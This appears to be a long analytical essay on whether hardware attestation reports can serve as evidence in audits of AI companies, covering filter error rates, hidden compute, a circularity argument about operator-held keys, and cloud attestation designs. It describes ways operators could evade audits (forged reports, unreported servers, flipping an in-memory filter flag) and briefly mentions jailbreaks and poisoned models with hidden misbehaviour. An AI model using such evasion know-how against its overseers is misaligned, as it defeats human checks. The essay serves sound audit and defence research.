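| 1 | The key has signed only inside genuine hardware | The manufacturer certified the key and hasn't revoked the certificate | Nobody has copied the key, and the manufacturer certified only keys that real chips hold |
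| 2 | The hardware works as designed | The chip is a model with no known unfixable flaw | The chip has no undiscovered flaw, and nobody has tampered with it |
| 3 | The firmware works as designed | The version is recent enough and debugging is off | The version has no undiscovered flaw |

The verifier can check the "then" half by comparing the versions, hash and nonce in the report with the values it expects. If condition 1 fails, a match proves nothing, because anyone with a copy of the key can sign a report containing those values.

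When the conditions hold, a valid report rules out three ways to cheat that Asad and colleagues say are possible without attestation: running the workload unencrypted while claiming otherwise, modifying the code before loading it, and running a different program. None of these would produce the right report. Bicakci adds that the strength of the evidence depends partly on how current the list of approved hashes is. If someone finds a serious bug in an approved program, the program's hash stays the same, so the report will keep passing until someone removes the hash from the list.

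Even the testable part of condition 3 can fail. WhatsApp's app used to read the firmware version from the report, where the firmware itself entered it. Trail of Bits pointed out that an attacker who controlled old, vulnerable firmware could enter a newer version. The app now takes the version from AMD's certificate for the signing key, which the firmware can't change.

A valid report does not establish that the software does what its author says, that it is still running as it started, that the model behaves safely, or that nothing else is running, though people often read these claims into it.

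### What the software does

*AI Identity* (2026) observes that a TEE runs whatever code the operator loads. A safety filter that blocks nothing can therefore have a valid report. Gloria Z separates deployment integrity, meaning that a specific program is running unaltered, from software correctness, meaning that the program follows the policy. Attestation provides evidence only of deployment integrity. The approved program may still contain a bug, or its kernel may have a flaw that lets someone switch off the integrity checks.

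*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes earlier work by Haldar and colleagues on "semantic" attestation, which covers higher-level properties of a program instead of just its hash. Imamura's *Attestable Audit* (2026) presents a design of this kind that uses two TEE programs. The first is a trusted builder, which certifies that source code with a particular hash produced a binary with a particular measurement. The second runs automated checks on the source and certifies the results for that hash. An auditor who receives a report with that measurement can then conclude that the running program came from source code that passed the checks, without seeing the source or the binary.

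The auditor learns only about the properties that the checks cover. Imamura's prototype ran Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for common security mistakes. A clean Bandit result wouldn't show that every request passes through the filter. Somebody would have to write a check for that property or read the code.

### After the software starts

The measurement describes the software as it started, but a machine can pass at start-up and later load unauthorised code or begin copying data out (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026). Their draft, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, comes from the research organisation MITRE and two companies. It proposes collecting evidence for as long as the machine runs, every 60 seconds by default. Software inside the TEE would hash important kernel tables, list the loaded kernel modules, and record new programs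 and outgoing connections. A machine that sent no evidence for two intervals would lose its trusted status.

This would catch many intrusions, but not every change that matters to an auditor. Suppose the program reads "filter=on" at start-up and stores the setting in memory as a 1. Someone who exploits a bug to change the 1 to a 0 turns the filter off without touching a file, a kernel table or the list of running programs. Spina and colleagues put such attacks out of scope, and their example is changing a flag that marks a user as an administrator. They also warn that the measurements may miss Python code that a program loads while running, and much AI software is written in Python. The application's operator decides what counts as normal behaviour, so in an audit the company under suspicion would set the rules for its own monitoring.

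Proof of execution is narrower. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) describes it as evidence that a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output. Like a report containing the hash of a prompt and answer, it provides evidence about one computation but not about what the machine did before or afterwards.

### How the model behaves

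The Proof-of-Guardrail prototype shows that a valid report can accompany an unsafe answer. Jin and colleagues found that its content filter missed nearly half of the unsafe text, and that 41% of the text it flagged was safe. A separate fact-checking filter missed 19% of the false responses. The reports were still correct in all these cases, because the filters had run.

A developer who finds a way past the filter can use the proof to mislead people. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a financial news agent gives false advice and presents a genuine proof that the filter checked it. A user can also bypass the model's own safety training with a carefully worded prompt, and the measurement doesn't change because prompts arrive after start-up.

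The hash also doesn't reveal a problem that was already in the model when someone approved it. If poisoned training data taught the model to behave badly in rare circumstances, the approved hash is that of the poisoned model. Spina and colleagues leave outside monitoring tools to detect changes in a model's outputs, and haven't yet defined how to report the results. An auditor who wants evidence of safe behaviour therefore has to test the model, and can use attestation only to link the test results to the model in use.

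### What else is running

Even if the auditor has reviewed the code, tested the model and found nothing wrong, the operator could still run a different model elsewhere. Gloria Z describes a scheme in which AI companies declare their workloads, much as countries declare nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The auditor must then verify that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the policy, and that the declarations are complete. Checking completeness means establishing an upper bound on undeclared computation.

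An attestation report can help show that a declaration is accurate and, with a review of the code, that it complies with the policy. But the report contains no information about other machines. The operator's hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine alongside the attested one, running a different model without monitoring. The attested machine can't detect the second one because TEEs are isolated from each other, which also protects customers from one another.

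The operator could cheat more easily by leaving whole servers out. A data centre with 10,000 GPUs, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. If the operator attests 1,237 of them, the auditor receives 1,237 valid reports and nothing from the other 13, which hold just over 1% of the GPUs. The operator could also attest every server once a day and run other work on each one for 14 minutes between reports, which is also about 1% of total GPU time.

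Gloria Z works out what 1% could do:

- 10,000 GPUs at 10^15 operations a second perform 10^19 operations a second.
- 1% of that is 10^17 operations a second.
- At that rate, 10^24 operations take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

The 10^24 figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would ban training runs above that size and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The hidden 1% would pass the lower threshold in about 28 hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, which would take the hidden GPUs about 15 months.

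The result depends heavily on the size of the data centre and the share that goes unreported. These are the times needed to reach 10^24 operations:

| Unreported share | 10,000 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,157 days | 116 days |
| 1% | 116 days | 12 days |
| 5% | 23 days | 2.3 days |

The calculation assumes the GPUs run at full speed. At half speed, which is closer to what real training achieves, the 116 days become 231. Faster chips would shorten the time again. An auditor who accepts a fixed percentage of unexplained computation accepts a larger amount every time the operator expands. The draft treaty's limit outside monitored sites is the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100s. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the hidden 1% would be about six times that limit, inside a building the auditor believes it is monitoring.

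*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides undeclared computing into unreported use of known data centres and use of hidden ones. It argues that a rational cheat will choose the violation the auditor is least likely to detect, so a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Better reports from the 1,237 servers would therefore make the other 13 more attractive to a cheat.

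An auditor could respond by requiring a report from every chip in the building. The auditor would need a list of the chips from someone other than the operator, and reports frequent enough that the operator couldn't make use of the gaps between them. The attested software would also have to control the whole server, so that nobody could start a second virtual machine beside it. Baker and colleagues outline a stronger version in which each AI chip can run only approved system software, which signs a certificate for every workload. The operator then couldn't delete a certificate or avoid creating one.

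That would be nearly complete for a known data centre, but every chip would have to resist tampering by its owner. Baker and colleagues judged that the security features of 2025 AI chips and the next generation were unlikely to be robust enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel and AMD confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. They also note that the system software would have to recognise models and data that the operator had disguised.

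Other proposals look for undeclared work from outside the chips, by measuring power, recording network traffic or repeating samples of the declared work. Hidden data centres need a separate search. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), for example, looks for them in a national grid's electricity use and leaves inspectors to check what the declared sites are doing.

### Integrity and coverage

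The 1,237 reports are good evidence about 1,237 servers, but not about the data centre as a whole. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, call this the difference between a record's integrity (who could have altered it) and its coverage (how much of the subject it describes).

For example, one company checked 3,413 public web addresses and recorded hashes of what it found. It had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the software had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it was set to read. The hash of such a page is correct, and a chip could sign it, but it covers only the beginning of the page, so it would stay the same if somebody changed the end.

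The same thing could happen to the AI company's audit log. Suppose the attested logging program records only the first 2,000 characters of each prompt. Every entry would be genuine, and nobody could alter it without detection, but an auditor searching for a forbidden request would miss one that began after that point.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by the strongest attacker it can withstand. Records from attested software can get a 3, but that grade holds only if nobody has compromised the root of trust. A truncated record can also get a 3, so they require a separate statement of scope for every record that supports an audit's conclusion. The statement gives the population that the record came from, what the auditor excluded and why, and whether the observation finished. Without it, an auditor may use the record to draw conclusions only about what was observed.

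An honest operator of the data centre would state a population of 1,250 servers and explain the 13 exclusions, perhaps as servers under repair. The auditor could then ask to see those 13. But a dishonest operator could state a population of 1,237 with no exclusions, and the statement would look complete. The auditor therefore needs the total from another source, such as the manufacturer's sales records.

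### Common claims and the evidence they need

Claims that something didn't happen are especially hard to support, because the auditor has to rule out every place where it could have happened. For "no data was kept", the auditor must consider every other system on the route as well as the attested program's source code. In Meta's design for WhatsApp, a request passes through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Meta. The relay can't read the message, but it handles the address, and the attestation report on Meta's machine contains no evidence of whether the relay keeps that address.

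The table assumes that all three conditions hold:

| Claim | What a valid report contributes | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "The approved model answered" | Approved software started in the environment that answered the challenge | A measured check of the model's weights and serving settings, and a report or connection that ties this answer to that software |
| "The filter checked every request" | The approved software, including the filter, started | A code review showing that no request can bypass the filter, evidence that it stayed on, and proof that no requests went to other machines |
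| "The model is safe" | The software and settings match those that somebody tested, if the measurement covers them | Tests of that exact version, the filter's error rates, and monitoring for new ways around it |
| "No data was kept" | The program that handled the data has a known hash | A review of its source and a reproducible build, control over every unmeasured input, and evidence about the app, relays and outside services that also handled the data |
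| "No training took place" | The attested machines started software that, according to a code review, can't train models | An independent list of all the chips, evidence of what each one did throughout the period, an outside check on total computation, and a search for undeclared sites |

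## The circularity argument, premise by premise

Of the three conditions behind a valid report, the first matters most in an audit. The attestation key must have signed only inside genuine hardware, and nobody has more to gain from breaking that condition than the operator. If the operator can break it, the audit becomes circular:

1. A report is evidence only so far as it would be hard to obtain if its content were false.
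2. An operator who can use, issue or extract the attestation key can obtain a valid report whatever its machines are running.
3. The operator under audit gains from a favourable report.
4. The auditor must therefore already trust the operator in order to trust the report, whose purpose was to replace that trust.

If the operator has no such access to the key, premise 2 doesn't apply and the report keeps its value. "Use" here means signing contents the operator chooses, not just requesting a report that the hardware fills in.

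### Premise 1: how much a report should change the auditor's mind

A till receipt is good evidence of a purchase if only the shop can print one, and no evidence if customers can print their own. The likelihood ratio puts a number on the difference:

likelihood ratio = chance of a valid report if the operator is compliant / chance of a valid report if it is not

Bayes' rule then tells the auditor how far to change its opinion:

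odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The following numbers are illustrative. Before seeing a report, the auditor thinks there is a 0.8 probability that server 17 runs the approved software, so the odds are 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A compliant operator always produces a valid report, which makes the top of the ratio 1. The bottom depends on how easily a non-compliant operator could get one:

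| Chance of a valid report if non-compliant | Likelihood ratio | Odds after the report | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 / 0.01 = 100 | 4 × 100 = 400 | 400 / 401 = 0.9975 |
| 30% | 1 / 0.3 = 3.33 | 4 × 3.33 = 13.3 | 13.3 / 14.3 = 0.93 |
| 100%, with free access to the key | 1 / 1 = 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 / 5 = 0.8 |

In the first row, the auditor's doubt falls from 1 in 5 to 1 in 401. In the last row, the auditor learns nothing about server 17, even after carrying out all six checks correctly.

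Collecting more reports may not help. The 1% more plausibly stands for the chance that a non-compliant operator has obtained the key than for an independent chance that each report is false. An operator with the key can sign a thousand false reports as easily as one, so the ratio would stay at 100 however many reports arrive. If the chances were independent, two reports would give a ratio of 100 × 100 = 10,000.

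An operator with free access to the key can sign anything and never has to fail a challenge, so the auditor also loses the evidence that failures would provide. Suppose that breakdowns cause a compliant operator to fail 5% of challenges, while a non-compliant operator without the key fails 99%. After one failure, the odds of compliance fall from 4 to 4 × 0.05 / 0.99 ≈ 0.2, a probability of about 0.17, which gives the auditor good reason to investigate.

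### Premise 2: access to the key

People who design attestation systems accept this premise. RFC 9334, IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, warns that anyone who compromises the attester, or the factory process that installs its keys, can forge evidence. Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, contrasts this with the usual security advice for internet protocols, which assumes an attacker between two trusted computers. In remote attestation, the attacker may control one of those computers, with full access to its software or the device itself, and may be able to extract its keys, which is the operator's position in an audit.

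A key extracted from one chip may be enough to sign reports for a whole data centre, and an operator who certifies its own keys wouldn't need to extract any. An operator who supplies the reference values can mislead the auditor without compromising any key, so Imamura treats the developer as an attacker who may present forged, outdated or mismatched values.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system that contains the whole circularity. It lets organisations check each other's AI agents before answering their requests. The organisation that sends an agent records the agent's approved model, tools and system prompt in an identity token. With each request, the agent's host sends a signed report of what the agent is currently running, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token.

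In a simulation, Nguyen and Husain secretly replaced an agent's model. The attack succeeded in all 75 trials without their check, which compares the agent's current values with approved ones, and in none with it. The simulation ran in a single process and compared the values directly, without signed reports or protected hardware. It shows that the comparison catches a change made without the organisation's knowledge. But the organisation supplies the approved values and runs the host that reports the current ones, so it could swap the model and make the host report the old one. Nguyen and Husain say that their system can detect changes on trustworthy hosts but can't independently detect false reports from compromised ones. If a chip signed whatever its operator asked, the receiving organisation would still be unable to detect false reports independently.

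### Premise 3: the motive

The operator wants to pass the audit, and cheating may save it money. The premise doesn't accuse any particular company of cheating. It requires only that the auditor can't rule out cheating at the start, since an auditor who assumes the company is honest can't also test whether it is.

Many audits do assume it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system and largely takes the company's word. At the next, the auditor spends months gathering direct evidence and can find negligence, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At the third, the auditor has continuous access for years and can detect most concealment, but could miss extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring.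 A very sceptical party therefore wouldn't rely on a third-level audit when the stakes were very high.

The fourth level is meant to catch even a well-resourced company that takes every opportunity to cheat. It combines hardware attestation with destructive tests on sample chips, unannounced inspections, several audit teams with no shared dependencies, and rewards for whistleblowers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged this level infeasible but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They evidently don't expect a signed report alone to settle whether a company is cheating.

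An attestation report can still be useful at the lower levels when the operator has access to the key, because it can reveal honest mistakes. Suppose half of the auditor's 0.2 doubt concerns accidents, such as an engineer turning off the filter for a test and forgetting to turn it back on, and the other half concerns deliberate cheating. A company that doesn't know about the mistake has no reason to forge anything, so its report will contain the wrong measurement and fail. A valid report therefore rules out the accident and raises the probability of compliance from 0.8 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89. It also raises the probability of deliberate cheating, from 0.10 to 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11.

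### The conclusion: where the probabilities come from

When the operator can't reach the key, the 1% in the first row of the table depends mostly on the chip. Researchers can attack the same model of chip in their own laboratories to learn how hard it is to forge a report, whether or not they trust the company that owns server 17.

When the operator can sign at will, the figure has to come from the auditor's opinion of the company. The auditor might think that a company in breach of the rules would lie about it only 30% of the time, perhaps because its managers have scruples. The table then gives 0.93, but the whole increase from 0.8 comes from that opinion. An auditor who thought the company would always lie would stay at 0.8. The report therefore raises the auditor's confidence only to the extent that the auditor already trusts the operator not to lie.

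### The logbook and the flight recorder

Sokolov contrasts the flight recorder, which outsiders build, seal and open, with the crew's logbook. The crew may keep the logbook honestly and carefully, and it may be hard to alter without leaving a trace, but it is still their own account. Investigators can believe the recorder without relying on the crew's word.

An AI company's software logs are like the logbook. In Sokolov's phrase, "the witness is also the suspect". A chip's signed report is more like the recorder, provided that the company can't make the chip sign whatever the company wants. If it can, the company is like an airline that owns the manufacturer's sealing tool. The airline could open the recorder, replace the recording and put on a new seal, and the investigator would find the seal intact.

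The comparison also makes the chip look more trustworthy than it is. An airline keeps its recorders in its own aircraft for years, but it can't predict which flight will crash, and investigators take the recorder away after a crash. An AI company knows that the auditor will read every report it sends, and it keeps the chip afterwards.

### Grading evidence by the attacker it survives

The logbook and recorder are two points on the scale of evidence that Ghanem and Al-Bander grade from 0 to 3. In their scheme the "provider" is the company that supplies the agent, which in an audit would usually be the operator:

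| Grade | Evidence | Tampering that the auditor could newly detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | None |
| 1 | Logs that the provider controls | The agent edits or leaves out entries |
| 2 | Signed records in a log with an outside witness | The operator, host or provider changes a record after logging it |
| 3 | Records made inside attested software, or with a mathematical proof of the computation | The provider fabricates a record before logging it |

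The mathematical proofs aren't yet practical for the largest models, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander, so for now grade 3 mostly means attestation. Their table also includes a kind of tampering that no grade detects, compromise of the attestation root. They assume that nobody has compromised the root or the outside witness, and they describe grade 3 as "not a soundness guarantee".

An operator with access to the key violates that assumption. It can fabricate records before logging them, which grade 3 rules out and grade 2 does not. Its attested records therefore qualify only for grade 2 if an outside party witnesses the log, and for grade 1 if the operator also controls the log.

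Losing a grade of evidence could be decisive. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit on its evidence, on who controls the auditor, and on how many components, such as an AI model, the auditor shares with the system under audit. They then calculate how likely an audit is to find and report various faults for each of the 64 combinations of grades. With their original four faults, moving from grade 2 to grade 3 evidence made no difference. When they added a fifth, fabrication before logging, every combination with evidence below grade 3 scored zero in the worst case, and only 12 of the 64 scored above zero. Even a regulator's own auditor with excellent methods would score zero in the worst case if the company could fabricate the evidence.

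The probabilities in this model are assumptions, and the zeros follow from how it defines the grades, so the model doesn't measure how real audits perform. It does show that attestation is useful in the scheme because it prevents fabrication, but attestation can't stop an operator who has the key from fabricating.

A false report could also raise a second grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose checking which model and settings an agent uses by reading them from attested software. A company that forged this information could make the auditor's tools appear to share nothing with the agent even if both ran on the same model and so had the same blind spots.

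### "Every chain of trust ends somewhere"

Defenders of attestation can object that the argument demands too much, because every system of evidence rests on assumptions. The IETF document uses the term "roots of trust" for components that somebody has to vouch for because they produce no evidence about themselves. It also describes a regress in the factory, where the key that protects an attestation key during installation needs protection of its own, which may require another key, and so on. Manufacturers stop the regress partly with physical security, which can be as simple as a locked door.

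Designers who remove one trusted party often come to depend on another. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026) describes how devices can sign documents together without a certificate authority, the outside body that normally vouches for keys. The scheme moves that trust to the hardware manufacturer. Sokolov likewise writes that attestation moves the question of trust "rather than dissolving it".

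These points are true, and they refute the claim that attestation is worthless because it rests on assumptions. But the circularity argument is about whom the auditor must ultimately trust. If the certificate chain ends with a chip maker that has no stake in the audit, attestation is an improvement because the auditor trusts the chip maker instead of the company under suspicion. If the chain ends with the operator, the auditor still has to trust the party it doubted, however many certificates come in between.

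A chain can also end in something outsiders can inspect. In Imamura's design, the program that audits a company's secret code must match published source, because otherwise trust would shift to whoever supplied that program's measurement. The company keeps its code private but can't choose what the auditing program does.

### "A signed lie is lasting proof of fraud"

An operator might say by phone that the filter is on and later deny having said so. A signed report naming a particular measurement and nonce is much harder to disown, a property lawyers and cryptographers call non-repudiation. If investigators discover years later that server 17 was running something else, they will have a precise, signed false statement.

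An attestation report does less than one might expect to stop the operator from later denying it, because it carries the chip's signature rather than the operator's. An operator confronted with a false report can say that a thief or rogue employee extracted the chip's key. The easier it is to extract keys from that type of chip, the more believable the excuse. Nguyen and Husain similarly say that their system's log of agents' actions prevents later denial only if nobody has stolen the organisation's signing key. An auditor could weaken the excuse by requiring a senior manager to countersign each report with a company key and accept responsibility for its contents.

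Someone also has to discover the lie. Suppose a cheaper model would save the company $10 million, and exposure would cost it $100 million. A company that cares only about money will cheat unless the chance of discovery is above 10%. The false report doesn't raise that chance, because it passes every check. Discovery has to come from a leak, an inspection or some other independent evidence, and the auditor had hoped the report would provide that kind of evidence.

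The objection therefore still allows signed reports to be useful for accountability. They make fraud easier to punish once somebody has found it by other means, so an auditor should keep them.

### "Reputation and whistleblowers keep companies honest"

A large AI company has real reasons not to deceive an auditor, because its employees might expose the deception and proof of it would alarm customers and investors. Brundage and colleagues include whistleblower rewards in their highest level of assurance, though alongside measures that don't depend on the company's staff.

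Whistleblowing works best against frauds that need many participants. Suppose each person who knows about a fraud has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. If 50 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If three know, the chance is 14%. Running an undeclared training project might take dozens of people, but one or two engineers with access to a key could forge the reports. Others at the company may know that a different model is running but not know what the company told the auditor.

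Like legal penalties, damage to a provider's reputation depends on someone discovering the violation. The security company Dragos used its own test prompts to catch AI providers ignoring its data retention settings. The providers' wish to appear trustworthy hadn't been enough to prevent this.

If such pressures reduce the chance that a non-compliant operator sends a false report from 100% to 30%, a valid report raises the auditor's probability of compliance from 0.8 to 0.93. That gain is worthwhile, but it comes from the pressures rather than the attestation. The managers would face the same pressures if they signed an ordinary letter stating that the filter was on, so the letter would deserve about as much belief as the report.

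### "Public logs stop a company telling different stories"

An operator might show the auditor a record in which the filter is on, and show a customer who dislikes the filter a record in which it is off. This is called equivocation. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes a general design for public logs of signed statements, which the IETF has published as RFC 9943. Nobody can remove an entry from such a log, as with the logs that Tinfoil and WhatsApp use. An early draft, the IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2022), adds that a company can't hide its claims from auditors.

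The protection applies only within a single log. The 2022 draft required each log to be consistent with itself but assumed no consistency between different logs, and a later draft, IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2023), let producers register their statements with any log. A company could therefore register one account in one log and a different account in another. Auditors and customers would need to agree in advance on which log to rely on.

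A log also doesn't test whether a statement was true when the company entered it. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for records of decisions by AI systems, points out that anyone with a valid signing key can produce a well-formed, correctly signed false report. If the operator logs such a report for server 17, the auditor, the customers and the public will all see the same false report.

An outside witness who signs the state of the log makes later changes detectable, but the auditor has to know that the witness is independent. Abak doesn't accept a different signing key as proof of independence, since one party can control several keys. Among other measures, the IETF draft suggests protecting the log itself with trusted hardware and remote attestation. If the operator ran the log on its own machines, that protection would bring back the original problem.

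Consistency does make a lie harder to maintain. Suppose the company logs in March that all 1,250 of its servers ran the approved model. If an electricity bill or a former employee contradicts this in June, the company can't change the number to 1,100. The log preserves the claim for the auditor to test, but the evidence to test it must come from elsewhere.

### "The manufacturer could cheat too"

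Even if the operator can't reach the key, the auditor still depends on the chip maker, which could vouch for a fake TEE by choice or under a government's orders. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that a manufacturer and a spy agency who did this together couldn't necessarily read data inside a genuine TEE that was already running. That may reassure a customer worried about privacy, but it doesn't help an auditor, because an operator needs only a fake TEE with a valid report to cheat.

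A manufacturer can also make forgery possible by mistake. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites the ÆPIC Leak, a flaw in processor microcode that left old data readable in places where software should have found nothing. An attacker could use it to extract secrets and forge attestation reports with software alone.

These risks lower the value of every attestation report, but the manufacturer usually has much less reason to lie than the operator. Premise 3 applies to the operator because it gains from passing this particular audit. A manufacturer that lied to help one customer would risk the reputation of its whole product line.

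Suppose a non-compliant operator has a 1% chance of being able to extract the key, and there is a separate 0.5% chance that the manufacturer would help it cheat. The chance of a false report is then about 1.5%, the likelihood ratio is about 67, and the auditor's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.996. If the operator has free access to the key, the probability stays at 0.8 whether or not the manufacturer is honest.

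The calculation assumes that the operator and manufacturer are separate parties with separate interests. That assumption fails if one company both makes the chips and runs the machines. It may also fail if the AI company's government can give orders to the chip maker. An auditor from a rival country who put the chance of the manufacturer's help at 30% would be back to a probability of 0.93.

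## When the operator issues the key or runs the verifier

In several widely used attestation services, the company that runs the machines also signs the reports, certifies the keys, writes the software that takes the measurements, or runs the verifier. How much this matters in each case depends on whose help, if anyone's, the company would need to get a valid report for approved software while running something else.

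Who signs the report matters most when the signer is the company under audit. Suppose an AI company rents machines from Amazon, and Amazon signs the reports about the AI company's software. The AI company can't forge Amazon's signature, so its auditor gets evidence from another company, though that evidence is weaker if Amazon has invested in the AI company. If the auditor is checking an AI service that Amazon runs, Amazon is signing reports about its own software.

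### Amazon's Nitro Enclaves

A Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine that a customer attaches to an ordinary rented one. Its root of trust is Amazon's hypervisor, according to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*. The hypervisor measures the enclave's software and produces the report, and Amazon certifies the signing key through a chain that ends at its own root certificate, which is valid for 30 years. Neither Intel nor AMD signs the report or any certificate in the chain. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* explains that Amazon uses the same root certificate for reports on whole rented machines.

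The customer builds the enclave's image, so they know which measurements to expect. Anyone can check the signature against the published root, and the report can include a nonce and a public key. But AWS instructs verifiers to disable the revocation check, so they must rely on the certificates' expiry dates. The report also has no field for the hypervisor's version or measurement, so an auditor can't tell which version of Amazon's software produced it.

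Wilson (2026), an AWS vice president, explains Amazon's reasons for this design in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, writing that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust" and that engineers have to justify that trust. Amazon built the system so that its staff cannot log in to the hosts or read customers' memory, and it wrote this restriction into its contracts. It hired the security company NCC Group to review the architecture, and AWS quotes the finding that "as a matter of design" there were no gaps that would compromise AWS's claims. In 2026 Amazon added a component that isolates virtual machines from one another, backed by 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof.

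This is strong evidence for a customer worried about a rogue technician, but it doesn't constrain Amazon as a company. The proof covers isolation between virtual machines, and Amazon could still use its root key to certify a key held on a laptop, then use that key to sign any measurement it liked. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the confidential virtual machines of the three largest cloud providers but left out Nitro Enclaves because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider.

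The prototypes of Attestable Audits and Proof-of-Guardrail both ran on Nitro Enclaves. They can provide independent evidence about a developer who rents from Amazon, but an auditor using them to check Amazon's own models would be relying entirely on Amazon's claims.

### Azure's paravisor and verification service

On Azure, AMD or Intel hardware signs the report, but it mostly describes Microsoft's software. Microsoft puts a layer called a paravisor inside the confidential virtual machine, beneath the customer's operating system. The hardware measures the paravisor and the firmware. A virtual Trusted Platform Module (TPM) in the paravisor then records measurements of the operating system and signs them with its own key, which Microsoft certifies. Microsoft links the two sets of measurements by adding to the hardware's report a hash that covers this key.

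*Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample* (Suzaki, 2026) tested Intel machines on Google's cloud and Azure. Three of the four registers for the later stages of start-up held measurements on Google's machines, but all four held only zeros on Azure's. Intel's signature on an Azure quote therefore doesn't directly cover the customer's operating system, and the auditor has to rely on the paravisor for evidence about it.

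Microsoft has practical reasons for adding the paravisor. It notes that only an operating system fully adapted to confidential computing can run without one. The paravisor also gives customers the same interface for Windows and Linux on both makes of chip, and it prevents the operating system from accessing the virtual TPM's secrets.

To trust the virtual TPM's measurements, though, an auditor has to know what the paravisor does. Eisoldt and colleagues found that Azure was using a closed-source version in early 2025, although an open-source one, OpenHCL, already existed. Azure now uses OpenHCL, but outsiders still can't match a running copy to the published source, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 comparison whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual. Microsoft could therefore load a paravisor that starts one kernel and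 records the hash of another. The chip would report that paravisor's hash correctly, but only Microsoft could tell what code the hash represented.

Eisoldt and colleagues also found that the virtual TPM returned a hardware report stored at start-up, and that a verifier couldn't add a nonce to it. Microsoft's documentation describes a field for 64 bytes of the user's own data, which could hold a nonce.

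Microsoft also offers to check the reports through Microsoft Azure Attestation, which applies the customer's policy to the evidence and signs a verdict. The critical parts of the service run in an SGX enclave, which Microsoft says keeps the company "operationally out" of the trusted computing base. Anyone can check Intel's signature on the enclave's quote. To confirm that the enclave is Microsoft's verifier, they then compare the quote's MRSIGNER value with one that Microsoft supplies on request through its support page. MRSIGNER is a hash of the key that signed the enclave's code, so a match shows that Microsoft approved the code but not what the code does. The quote also contains a hash of the code, but Eisoldt and colleagues couldn't reproduce it because the source was closed.

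Customers can choose a different verifier, such as Intel Trust Authority, which Intel promotes as independent of cloud providers. On Azure, however, that service checks the operating system's measurements with a key that Microsoft's paravisor created, according to Intel's instructions. Changing the verifier prevents Microsoft from falsifying the verdict, but Microsoft's software still takes the measurements.

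### Google Cloud

Google gives customers standard Intel quotes directly from the hardware, which they can check with open-source tools. Intel certifies the signing key, so Google can't sign a quote by itself. But Google supplies both the virtual machine's firmware and the reference values for it, and outsiders can't rebuild the firmware from source. The firmware takes the first of the later measurements, so Google could falsify the record of the kernel, much as Microsoft could with its paravisor. Google also doesn't publish signed reference values for the ACPI tables, through which the WhatsApp auditors reached protected memory.

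In the first half of 2026, Google still did not sign any statement that a given Intel or AMD machine was in one of its data centres. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone can download Google's firmware, start it on a machine at home and get a report that looks as if it came from Google Cloud. Google was reportedly working on a way to tie Intel's quotes to Google's machines, possibly by the end of June 2026.

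Google certifies the keys of its virtual TPMs, according to *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026). It also runs Confidential Space, a managed service for customers' applications in which Google's own verifier checks the hardware's report and signs the result.

A signed statement of location would help an auditor whose subject rents from Google, but not an auditor of Google's own AI services.

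### A key for a cloud provider instead of a chip

AMD also lets cloud providers replace the key that each chip derives from its fused secret. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a key that is unique to a cloud provider and a firmware version. AMD derives this key from a secret seed that it keeps for each provider and processor generation, and certifies the key through a separate intermediate key. The certificate names the provider. In Suzaki's tests, Amazon's SEV-SNP machines used a VLEK, while those of Microsoft, Google and the Japanese provider Sakura used the chip's own key. Eisoldt and colleagues note that a shared key lets a provider move work between its machines.

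The provider loads the key into its processors but may not be able to read it. In *Add the SNP_VLEK_LOAD command*, a Linux kernel patch, the key material arrives from AMD as 432 bytes of wrapped "opaque data". Wrapping normally means encryption, presumably so that only the AMD Secure Processor can recover the key. If so, the provider would need AMD's help or a successful attack on a chip to sign a false report.

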